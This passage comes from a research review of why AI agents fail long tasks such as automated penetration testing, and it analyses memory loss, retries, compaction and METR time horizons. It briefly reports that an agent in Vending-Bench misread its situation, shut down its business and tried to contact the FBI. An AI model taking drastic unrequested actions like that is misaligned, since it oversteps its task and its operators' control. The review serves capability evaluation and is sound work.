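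In clearer cases, models failed to use text that was in the prompt. In the 2023 Hack The Box experiment, GPT-4 routinely made up syntax for the browsing tool, even though its instructions gave the correct syntax. Wei and colleagues found that their agent often got stuck issuing the same command without making progress, and they warned that allowing more steps would not easily fix this. An agent that issues the same command many times in a row has its recent failures in the prompt. Low randomness in sampling can also produce such loops, and Kinniment and colleagues suspected that it did in their agents.

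Training may also lead models to favour a poor tactic. In the 2023 PentestGPT study, the three models suggested brute-force password guessing 235 times when the standard solution did not call for it. The researchers suspected that the models had learned this from reports of real break-ins, many of which involve password guessing. Even a model with a complete record of the run could keep suggesting it.

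In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) looked for the root causes of such failures. They tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as single agents, along with three modular agents (AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal) that divide the work among several components. The modular agents completed between 26% and 52% of subtasks, while GPT-4 alone completed 73% and Claude alone 65%. Modular agents can lose information even when no context window is full, because one component may fail to pass a result to the next.

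The study attributes 68% of looping and repetition to prompts that did not tell the agent when to stop, 22% to missing shared memory between components, and 10% to a tendency to repeat "safe" steps. On these figures, lost information caused less than a quarter of the loops, even though the study describes looping as an indicator of poor context retention.

Context limits mattered more in another group of failures, in which agents missed hints or did not complete difficult stages. Huang and colleagues attribute half of these failures to the context window, but they describe the problem as information buried in long prompts, which means the information was still in the window. A larger window might make this worse if the scaffold filled it with more output.

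### What happened when agents kept a record

If forgetting causes many failures, agents that keep a record of their work should do noticeably better. Some Cybench agents listed their past commands and carried the list forward at every step, so it lasted beyond the three-step limit. Counting the best of three attempts, GPT-4o solved seven of the 40 tasks in the version with the list and five in the bare version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven with the list and six in the bare version. These differences are small, and the reflection and planning in the version with the list may also account for them.

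PentestGPT's results depended on which model it used. The system keeps a structured record of the whole attack to counter lost context. In 2023, Deng and colleagues reported that it completed 59% more subtasks than GPT-4 did on its own. But when Kong and colleagues automated PentestGPT and ran it with Llama 3.1 405B, it completed three of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks, no more than the model did alone. Over five attempts, it completed 84 of 210 subtasks at least once, while the model alone completed 103. The automation may have made the system less effective, but the result suggests that a record helps only if the model can maintain and act on it.

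Huang and colleagues added different functions to the three modular agents and reported how much each addition increased the share of subtasks completed. The table gives the gains in percentage points for three of the five additions.

| Agent | Original completion rate | Shared memory | Messages between components | Adaptive planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +12.3 | +15.6 | +27.1 |
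| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +13.7 | +16.2 | +11.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +4.2 | +11.8 | +20.3 |

By these numbers, memory helps, but planning helps two of the three agents much more. However, for every agent, the original rate and the gains from all five additions add up to exactly 100%, which would be very unlikely to happen three times if the gains had been measured separately. Each gain may instead be that remedy's share of the agent's failures. If so, the gains reflect how the researchers classified the failures and are little evidence of what shared memory achieves in practice.

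Wei and colleagues made a more useful comparison, although it tested memory between attempts rather than within one. Normally, each new attempt at a task starts with an empty history, so the agent can repeat its earlier mistakes. In another version, the model read the record of a failed attempt and wrote a short note for the next, with one thing to stop doing and up to three ideas to try. On 36 capture-the-flag tasks, repeated attempts with these notes succeeded more often than the same number without them. Both versions used the same underlying model, so a record of past failures probably helped. But some of the gain may have come from the new ideas in the notes, which the model came up with while reviewing a finished attempt instead of choosing its next command.

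## How errors, retries and memory decide the outcome of a long task

An agent can get nearly every stage of an attack right and still fail most of its attempts, because one uncorrected error may be enough to end the attack. If an attack requires n stages, and the agent completes each with probability p regardless of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability pⁿ.

AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, each a stage of the attack that may take the agent many turns of its loop. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 72% chance of finishing all 32. At 95% per step the chance falls to 19%, and at 90% it falls to 3%. To finish half of its attempts, the agent would have to succeed at each step about 97.9% of the time.

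Small improvements therefore matter a great deal once an agent is already good. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with an overall success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, although its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point. This may partly explain why the agents AISI tested in 2024 completed no long software tasks, while agents in 2026 completed whole cyber ranges.

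### Retries, and what forgetting does to them

An agent that can retry a stage does far better. With k independent attempts, it fails the stage only if every attempt fails, so it completes the stage with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows the chance of completing all 32 stages.

| Success rate per attempt | One attempt per stage | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
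| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 5% | 42% |

If each attempt at a stage has a 90% chance of success, allowing the agent three attempts per stage raises its chance of finishing from 3% to 97%. On average, it needs fewer than four extra attempts in the whole run.

The gain disappears if the agent forgets what failed and tries it again. Let r be the probability that a retry merely repeats an approach that has already failed. Each retry then succeeds with probability (1 − r)p, and the agent completes the stage with probability

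1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − r)p)ᵏ⁻¹

With p = 0.9 and three attempts per stage, an agent that never repeats a failed approach finishes 97% of its runs. The completion rate falls to 71% if a quarter of retries are repeats, and to 37% if half are. An agent whose retries are all repeats finishes 3% of its runs, the same as an agent that never retries, but uses more tokens.

A record of failures helps even more when the agent has to search. If there are ten plausible ways into a machine and only one works, an agent that crosses off its failures needs at most ten attempts, and 5.5 on average. An agent that picks at random and remembers nothing needs ten on average, and has a 35% chance of not getting in within ten attempts. It does worse if it strongly prefers one of the nine wrong approaches.

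### Where hacking departs from the formulas

These figures hold only if attempts are independent, the agent notices each failure, and it can return to where it was before the failure. All three conditions often fail in hacking.

Attempts are not independent when they fail for a shared reason, such as something the model does not know, so PentestGPT's 47 failures to crack a single password hash should not be counted as 47 separate chances. Even runs started from scratch tend to end the same way. METR has run many models repeatedly on the same tasks, most of them in software. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of these runs by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Forgetting can't explain the agreement,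 since a new run has no history to lose. Some tasks are beyond a given model, and more attempts help little with those.

Unnoticed failures do even more damage. A scan that misses a service, for instance, looks the same as a scan of a machine that doesn't offer it. If an agent succeeds at 90% of attempts but notices only half of its failures, it completes all 32 stages in 18% of runs with three attempts per stage. If it notices 90% of its failures, it completes them in 69% of runs. Unlimited attempts would barely raise the 18% figure, because the agent never retries a failure it hasn't noticed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reviewed failed runs and found that agents still struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out information.

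Some failures also can't be undone. An attempt may crash the target service, lock an account, or alert a defender who blocks the agent's access. The agent then can't try again, even if it remembers exactly what went wrong.

The formulas can also be too pessimistic. They assume a single route, but a real network may offer several, so an agent that fails at one stage may find a way around it. The formulas are most useful for showing that success on a long task depends more on noticing errors and trying something else than on avoiding errors.

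### When a record of errors leads to more errors

A record of past failures can also make a model worse. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task simple enough to rule out missing knowledge or poor planning as the cause. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

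All but the two smallest models were almost always right in the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the real history with an artificial one containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the cause. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, remained almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, the models did worse, including the largest.

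Sinha and colleagues named this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely next token, and after a series of wrong answers the most likely continuation may be another wrong answer.

Reasoning models did not show this effect. When the Qwen3 models could think before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, had made them less likely to continue a pattern. Another is that the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Avoiding the effect this way would only partly help a hacking agent, which has to look back at its failures to learn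 from them.

Telling the models to check their earlier answers did not reliably solve the problem. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but checking used so many tokens that they filled their context windows sooner, and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

When Sinha and colleagues showed a model without reasoning only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This depends on the task, and here the model needed only the latest total from its history. A hacking agent with the same restriction would see fewer of its own errors but would also lose the password it found an hour ago. It would do better to keep what it learned from a failure, such as that a certain tool doesn't work on a certain machine, and drop the failed commands. Wei and colleagues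 passed notes of this kind from one attempt to the next.

How often self-conditioning occurs outside the laboratory is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read published descriptions of failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar had happened in 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because an agent can also repeat a mistake when it has found no alternative. Newer models seem to repeat mistakes less often. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by GPT-4 with 32 by a later model and found the later one much more likely to adapt to a mistake than to repeat the failed action.

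### Do breakdowns coincide with a full context window?

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, looked at whether agents break down soon after their oldest messages start to disappear, as they should if lost history were the main cause of failure on long tasks. An agent ran a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages, using about 25 million tokens per run. It started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. The model's context included only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent could save notes in three kinds of external memory.

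The results varied widely between runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Most breakdowns began with the same error. On the morning an order was due, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its subagent to restock the machine. The goods were still in transit, so the subagent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, noticed that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

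These agents had misread their situation even though the fact they needed was still in their context. Backlund and Petersson go further and conclude that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. They base this partly on a comparison between the average day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up and the average day the model stopped selling.

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
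| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, but this is weak evidence against a link because it depends almost entirely on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Across the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which would happen if they came from a single run.

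The timing of the failures doesn't support the conclusion either. Backlund and Petersson were mainly testing whether long inputs confuse models, and they argue that such confusion should lower performance while the history is still growing. Forgetting should lower it only after the agent's memory is full, because the agent loses nothing before then. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory filled, three of them within a week.

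This doesn't show that forgetting caused the breakdowns. A model that uses many messages per simulated day will fill its memory and run into any other trouble on earlier dates, which would by itself produce a correlation. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro broke down long before they had lost anything from memory. GPT-4o mini, tested with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, got worse results with the larger ones, although there were only five runs of each. For these models, all released by early 2025, Vending-Bench gives good evidence that agents can fail with the relevant facts still in their context, but weak evidence that a full context window makes no difference.

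### Memory compared with other causes

A larger study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), sorted agents' failures by cause on long tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The researchers gradually lengthened the tasks, either by inserting subtasks that the agent could not skip or by joining separate tasks together. They measured length by the fewest actions that would solve the task, so wasted actions did not make a simple task count as a long one.

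As tasks grew longer, the success rate at first held steady or fell slowly, then dropped sharply beyond a certain length, which came very early for web tasks and later for operating systems and databases. If every subtask had the same chance of failure, the success rate would fall fastest at the beginning. The pattern therefore suggests that the chance of failure per subtask grew with the length of the task, though the added subtasks may also have been harder.

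The researchers sorted the failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven categories, which they divided into two groups:

| Group | Categories | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made during the run | Missed changes in the environment, misread instructions, poor planning, accumulated earlier errors | 72.5% |
| Limits of the agent's design | Lost history, ignored history, false assumptions | 27.5% |

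Context forgetting takes two forms, "lost history" and "ignored history". The group that includes them accounts for 27.5% of the failures, but it also includes false assumptions, so forgetting must account for less than 27.5%. That is compatible with the 18% that Deng and colleagues found in hacking attempts, although none of these tasks involved hacking.

Both figures are averages over tasks of different lengths, and Wang, Bai and colleagues report that forgetting and poor planning became more prominent as tasks grew longer. The categories also overlap, since an agent that forgets a constraint may then make a bad plan, and the failure could count as either. A language model assigned the labels. It agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 40 failures (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

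The researchers conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and they recommend better planning and memory mechanisms. Their experiments can't really support the conclusion about stronger models, because the published comparison covers two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and neither was its developer's strongest at the time.

### The half-life of an agent

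METR also measures how success declines as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, then fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. Most of the tasks are in software, but AISI estimates a similar kind of horizon for cyber tasks alone.

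The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same, however far it has got. (The minutes are those a human would need.) An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

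S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is pⁿ again, with each minute of human work as a stage. The agent's chance of success has a half-life. If it has an even chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all necessary, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

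Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. A 99% horizon would be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

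Across models the gap turned out to be wider. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies a factor of about three. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that the hazard falls as a task proceeds. Hamilton used a more flexible curve,

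S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k (no longer a number of attempts) determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is less than 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon.

The curves don't establish that an agent that has survived the early stages of a long task is less likely to fail later, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. Across all tasks, the agent fails in 30% of runs in the first hour, 24% of the remaining runs in the second and 19% of those still left in the third. The hazard, meaning the risk of failure per hour among runs that haven't yet failed, seems to fall even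 though it is constant within each task, because the surviving runs are increasingly those on easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to separate the two effects. If runs of the same task nearly always agree, differences between tasks must be large, and they could account for the apparent decline. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the hazard appeared to rise, as it would if errors built up during a run. In the newer data, this result held for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way, and for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. The result also depends on the untestable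 assumption that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one. It is therefore still unclear whether agents become more or less reliable during a long run.

### Why the longest time horizons are unreliable

METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails about half the time. As models improve, they solve nearly everything in the set, and the estimate depends more on a few very long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the earlier ones. By May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable even on the new set. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

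METR extended its measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. Zhao's results changed considerably with the source of the human times, so a horizon of a week deserves more caution than one of an hour.

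High reliability is even harder to measure. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) one-twentieth as long. An attacker who can try many times may accept a 50% chance of success, but someone who gets only one attempt needs to know the 99% horizon.

The new open-ended tasks also test what agents do when they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that automatically scored tasks exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own internal work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations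 of METR's chart implied. The two measures cover different tasks, so the slower growth doesn't refute METR's results. But it fits the retry formulas, since an agent that can't recognise its failures gains little from retrying.

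## What longer windows, summaries and outside notes restore

A retry helps an agent only if the agent can still tell what it tried before. Developers have three main ways to preserve that information. They can give the model a larger context window, so that more of the original history fits. They can use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary that the agent continues from. Or they can add external memory, which consists of notes, files or structured records that the agent keeps outside the window and reads back when it needs them.

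### Larger windows and context rot

Context windows have grown more than a hundredfold since 2023, when GPT-4's held 8,192 tokens. MiniMax's M3 model, announced in June 2026, has a window of a million tokens, for example. Many of the attacks that overflowed GPT-4's window would now fit easily.

Filling a long context window is expensive. The model processes the whole prompt at every step, so the total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent that fills a million-token window in 500-token steps processes about a billion tokens. Providers charge less for the part of the prompt that is unchanged from the previous step, because they can reuse some of the computation, but the cost still grows. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 8 million tokens over 154 turns for one coding model on software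 problems, a total that presumably counts the same history many times.

A larger window also doesn't guarantee that the model will use what is in it. A model's accuracy falls as its window fills, even before it reaches the limit. This effect is known as context rot, the title of a 2025 technical report by the company Chroma. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as the text grew longer, even though it still contained all the relevant information.

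Extra text causes trouble for agents partly because of what it contains. Li and colleagues point out that a long history accumulates flawed early reasoning, search results that no longer matter and abandoned attempts, which all keep influencing the model. A model that can solve a problem from a clean start often fails when its prompt includes its own earlier mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic task, too, wrong answers in the history led to more wrong answers.

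Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can sometimes do better when its history is repeatedly deleted. They ran three openly available models on web research questions that required many searches. In one version, the scaffold kept everything, and the run ended when the window was full or the agent had used up its permitted searches. In another, the scaffold deleted the entire history whenever the prompt reached 30% of the window. Deletion raised each model's average score, from 36.6% to 38.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash, from 54.6% to 57.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 48.9% to 52.1% for MiMo-V2-Flash. But deletion also let agents go on searching when they would otherwise have filled the window and stopped, so some of the gain may come from longer runs and not from cleaner prompts.

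On shorter tasks, agents can do much better with their full history than with a shortened one. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested MiniMax-M3 on tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, with at most 50 steps per run. The model completed 85.7% of the tasks with its full history, more than with any shortening method they tested.

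### How compaction works

Compaction adds a check to the agent loop. After each step, the scaffold

1. appends the action and its result to the context;
2. compares the length of the context with a set limit;
3. if the context is too long, has a model summarise it and puts the summary in its place;
4. continues the run.

Min and colleagues write this as a rule. Let z be the current context, a the new action, o its result and B the limit. The scaffold forms z′ = z + a + o, and the next context is

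z′ if |z′| ≤ B, or C(z′) if |z′| > B

where |z′| is the length of z′ and C is the model that writes the summary. The scaffold usually keeps the original instructions word for word, but for everything else the summary is now the only record. The next time the context reaches the limit, C summarises its own earlier summary along with the newer steps.

Small losses can therefore add up. Suppose the limit is 100,000 tokens and each summary takes 10,000. The scaffold compacts the history after the first 100,000 tokens and then after every further 90,000, so a run that produces a million tokens of new text goes through 11 compactions. If each one has a 95% chance of preserving a password, the password has a 57% chance of surviving all 11. In practice the odds depend on whether the summariser treats the password as important, which is hard to judge before the agent has found anything to use it on.

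### Why errors in a summary last

The agent cannot tell on its own that a summary is bad. Chen, Pan and colleagues explain that once the summary replaces the original text, every later step depends on it, so the agent acts consistently with the summary even if the summary is wrong. No error message appears, and the damage may become visible only when the task fails.

Summaries misled agents in several real runs. In one, an agent had three candidate answers to a research question and had partly verified one of them. The summary listed only the other two, so the agent investigated those and never returned to the partly verified one, which was correct. In another, an agent had removed a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program by following it.

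About 90% of the failures in their runs were omissions like the first case. The rest involved false or altered information, sometimes together with an omission. Omissions are particularly hard to detect because everything in a summary can be accurate even when it leaves out a fact the agent will need.

Chen, Pan and colleagues address this by delaying the switch to the summary. Their system writes the summary while the agent keeps working from the original history. A judge model then compares the summary with the steps the agent has just taken. If the summary lacks a fact that those steps relied on, or implies a different plan, the system corrects it before the agent starts using it. In tests with two fairly small models on web research and software tasks, this improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction.

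The method works because most errors show up quickly. On the web research tasks, 97% of the errors that changed the agent's behaviour did so at the first step after compaction. On the software tasks, the figure was 60% at the first step and 88% by the third. The method may work less well for hacking, where an agent may find a credential during reconnaissance and not need it until it reaches another machine a hundred steps later. If the summary left the credential out, the next two or three steps would not reveal the omission.

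### Repeated work after compaction

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out long command-line tasks. In one training campaign, the requested length of the summaries was mistakenly set to a value that did not match the space available in the context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The scaffold then fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had completed, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limit.

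The 98.3% refers to failed summaries, not failed tasks. The campaign continued to produce runs and rewards, so nothing stopped it automatically. Yang and colleagues note that the runs could also have been longer because the agents were doing useful extra work or because the reward had encouraged repetition. A penalty for long runs would have made the agents stop sooner without restoring their memory. The cause was a setting in the scaffold, and a more capable model would have had the same problem with it.

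Even summaries that work as intended can make an agent repeat itself. Min and colleagues restored AppWorld to the exact state in which compaction had occurred, then let the same model continue for up to five actions with either the original recent history or the summary. Across 4,640 short runs from 590 such points, the agent made about 11 more errors per 100 first actions when it had the summary. It also repeated earlier actions more often, especially from the second action onwards.

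This is better evidence about forgetting than a count of repeated commands, because the agent, the state of the applications and the task were the same. The agent could still get the information by querying the applications again. Min and colleagues think the summary made it harder for the agent to tell where it was in the task. When they compared decisions at the end of runs with the tightest limit, the agent recognised that it should stop in 67% of samples with the full history and 45% with the summary.

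They also measured how well a summary of recent steps preserves their effect on the agent's next action. They scored the distance between the agent's choices and those it made with the full history, from 0 (the same choices) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.149 when the scaffold kept the recent steps word for word, 0.233 when it summarised them and 0.289 when it left them out. Compared with leaving the steps out, summarising them reduced the distance by only about 40% as much as keeping them did.

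Compaction made the results worse and less reliable. MiniMax-M3's success rate fell from 85.7% with the full history to 71.4% with the best existing compression method at a limit of 4,096 tokens. Min and colleagues ran every task twice, and the share that the model solved in exactly one of the two runs rose from about 17% to 24%.

Much of this loss depends on the instructions for writing summaries. Min and colleagues improved the instructions by generating several summaries at the same point, checking which led to fewer errors and repeated actions, and having a model revise the instructions to favour the better ones. The new instructions raised MiniMax-M3's success rate to 77.1%. With the same instructions, a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 46.1% with the best of the older instructions and 82.7% with the full history. Min and colleagues call the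 study preliminary, and it covers one set of tasks with a window far smaller than either model needs. But the result for Kimi shows that a model that scores poorly after compaction may still do well with a better summary.

### When to compact

A scaffold that waits until the window is almost full to compact it keeps the original text for as long as possible, but the agent spends many steps working with a long, cluttered prompt. Compacting at regular intervals avoids some of this, but the summary may interrupt a line of reasoning. According to Chen, Pan and colleagues, Anthropic recommends compaction at about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

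The scaffold can also let the model decide when to compact. In Li and colleagues' system, SelfCompact, the scaffold periodically adds a question to the prompt about whether to compact now or continue. A short list of criteria says the model should compact when it has finished a subtask or is close to an answer, and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The model has to quote evidence from the history to justify its decision.

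The table shows the average success rates on the web research questions. The scaffold with regular summaries condensed the history each time it filled 30% of the context window. Another version kept only the last three turns at that point.

| Model | No compaction | Regular summaries | Last three turns only | Model's choice, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% | 41.5% | 41.2% | 46.4% |
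| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 63.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% | 54.7% | 55.4% | 59.2% |

Regular summaries did no better than keeping the last three turns. Min and colleagues also found that in AppWorld, dropping the oldest text worked about as well as summarising it until the context limit became very tight. At the tightest limit, agents succeeded 72.8% of the time with summaries and 42.2% without them. In both settings, the agent could look up lost information again. A hacking agent can repeat a scan, but it can't always recover a password it saw once, and repeating a failed login may lock the account.

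Letting the model choose when to summarise helped only if it had the criteria. Without them, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.0%, no better than with regular summaries. Li and colleagues conclude that these models could not reliably recognise when their context was deteriorating. They tested only openly available models and acknowledge that the strongest commercial ones may not need the criteria. They also did not test summarising just before the window was full.

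Summarizing at the wrong time can lose a correct answer. In a separate experiment on difficult mathematics problems, Li and colleagues tracked the answers of a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after regular summaries. Wrong answers became right 1,486 times, and right answers became wrong 1,009 times. The success rate would have been 52.9% instead of 41.4% if the scaffold had skipped every summary when the current answer was already right, though no real scaffold could do this without knowing the answers.

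The criterion about being stuck is especially relevant to hacking. An agent that has tried five ways into a machine without success has little progress to report, so a summary might reduce all five attempts to one sentence just when the agent most needs an exact list of them.

### How much the strongest models lose

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 recent models summarise an agent's history so that work can continue. The 200 tasks included 79 in web research, 96 in software and 25 in office work with files and tools. For each task, they stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had the model under test reduce the history to about a tenth of its length. Another agent, the same for every summary of a given kind of task, then tried to finish the work. It could take no more actions than the successful run had needed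 from that point.

| Model that wrote the summary | Web research | Software | Office work | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 43.2% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 56.7% |

The baseline for these figures is 100% only because the researchers kept just the tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its trial runs. An agent that normally solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three trial runs, and would still fail one new attempt in ten without any compaction. The limit on actions also makes the test harder, since an agent fails if it takes one more step than the original run. The loss from compaction is therefore probably smaller than the 31.5 points for Claude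 Opus 5 or the 43.3 points for the average model. The differences between models are more informative, because the same conditions applied to every summary.

The test also required much shorter summaries than most agents would need. The software histories averaged only 2,300 tokens at the earliest stopping point, and the model had to fit them into roughly 230. A current model could have kept the whole text. An agent whose summaries could run to thousands of tokens would probably lose less than these results show.

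What happened at different stages reveals more about memory than the overall scores:

| Point at which the history was replaced | Web research, with summary | Software, with summary | Software, with neither history nor summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In web research, summaries worked less well the later they came, because the agent's findings existed only in its history and there were more of them to lose. In software tasks, the agent's changes remained in the project's files, so the next agent could see much of what had been done even without a summary. The summary added nothing at the earliest stopping point but helped later, presumably because it recorded decisions and rejected ideas that the files did not show.

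When an agent hacks into a machine, its access and any program it has placed there persist, as an edited file does. But a list of passwords, a suspicion about a service or the result of a failed attack may exist only in the agent's history. An agent that loses its history halfway through an attack can therefore still have access to the network but no record of how it got in or what to try next.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also found that, in failed runs, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work when the summary had left out something critical. Other summaries presented a guess as an established fact or lost progress the agent had made, and these problems were more common in runs that ended early than in runs that used up all their actions. Compaction can thus cause both repetition, which researchers usually attribute to forgetting, and premature commitment, which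 they usually attribute to bad planning. Deng and colleagues classified forgetting and bad planning as separate causes of failed hacking attempts, but a faulty summary could lead to either.

### Files, selective deletion and subagents

External memory avoids some of these problems because it can preserve the exact text. An agent that saves a password to a file can read back every character after any number of compactions. But it has to recognise that the password is worth saving, remember that the file exists and find the right entry. Chen, Pan and colleagues note that systems that search old text for relevant passages can have trouble when the passages are noisy or resemble one another, as the results of repeated network scans often do.

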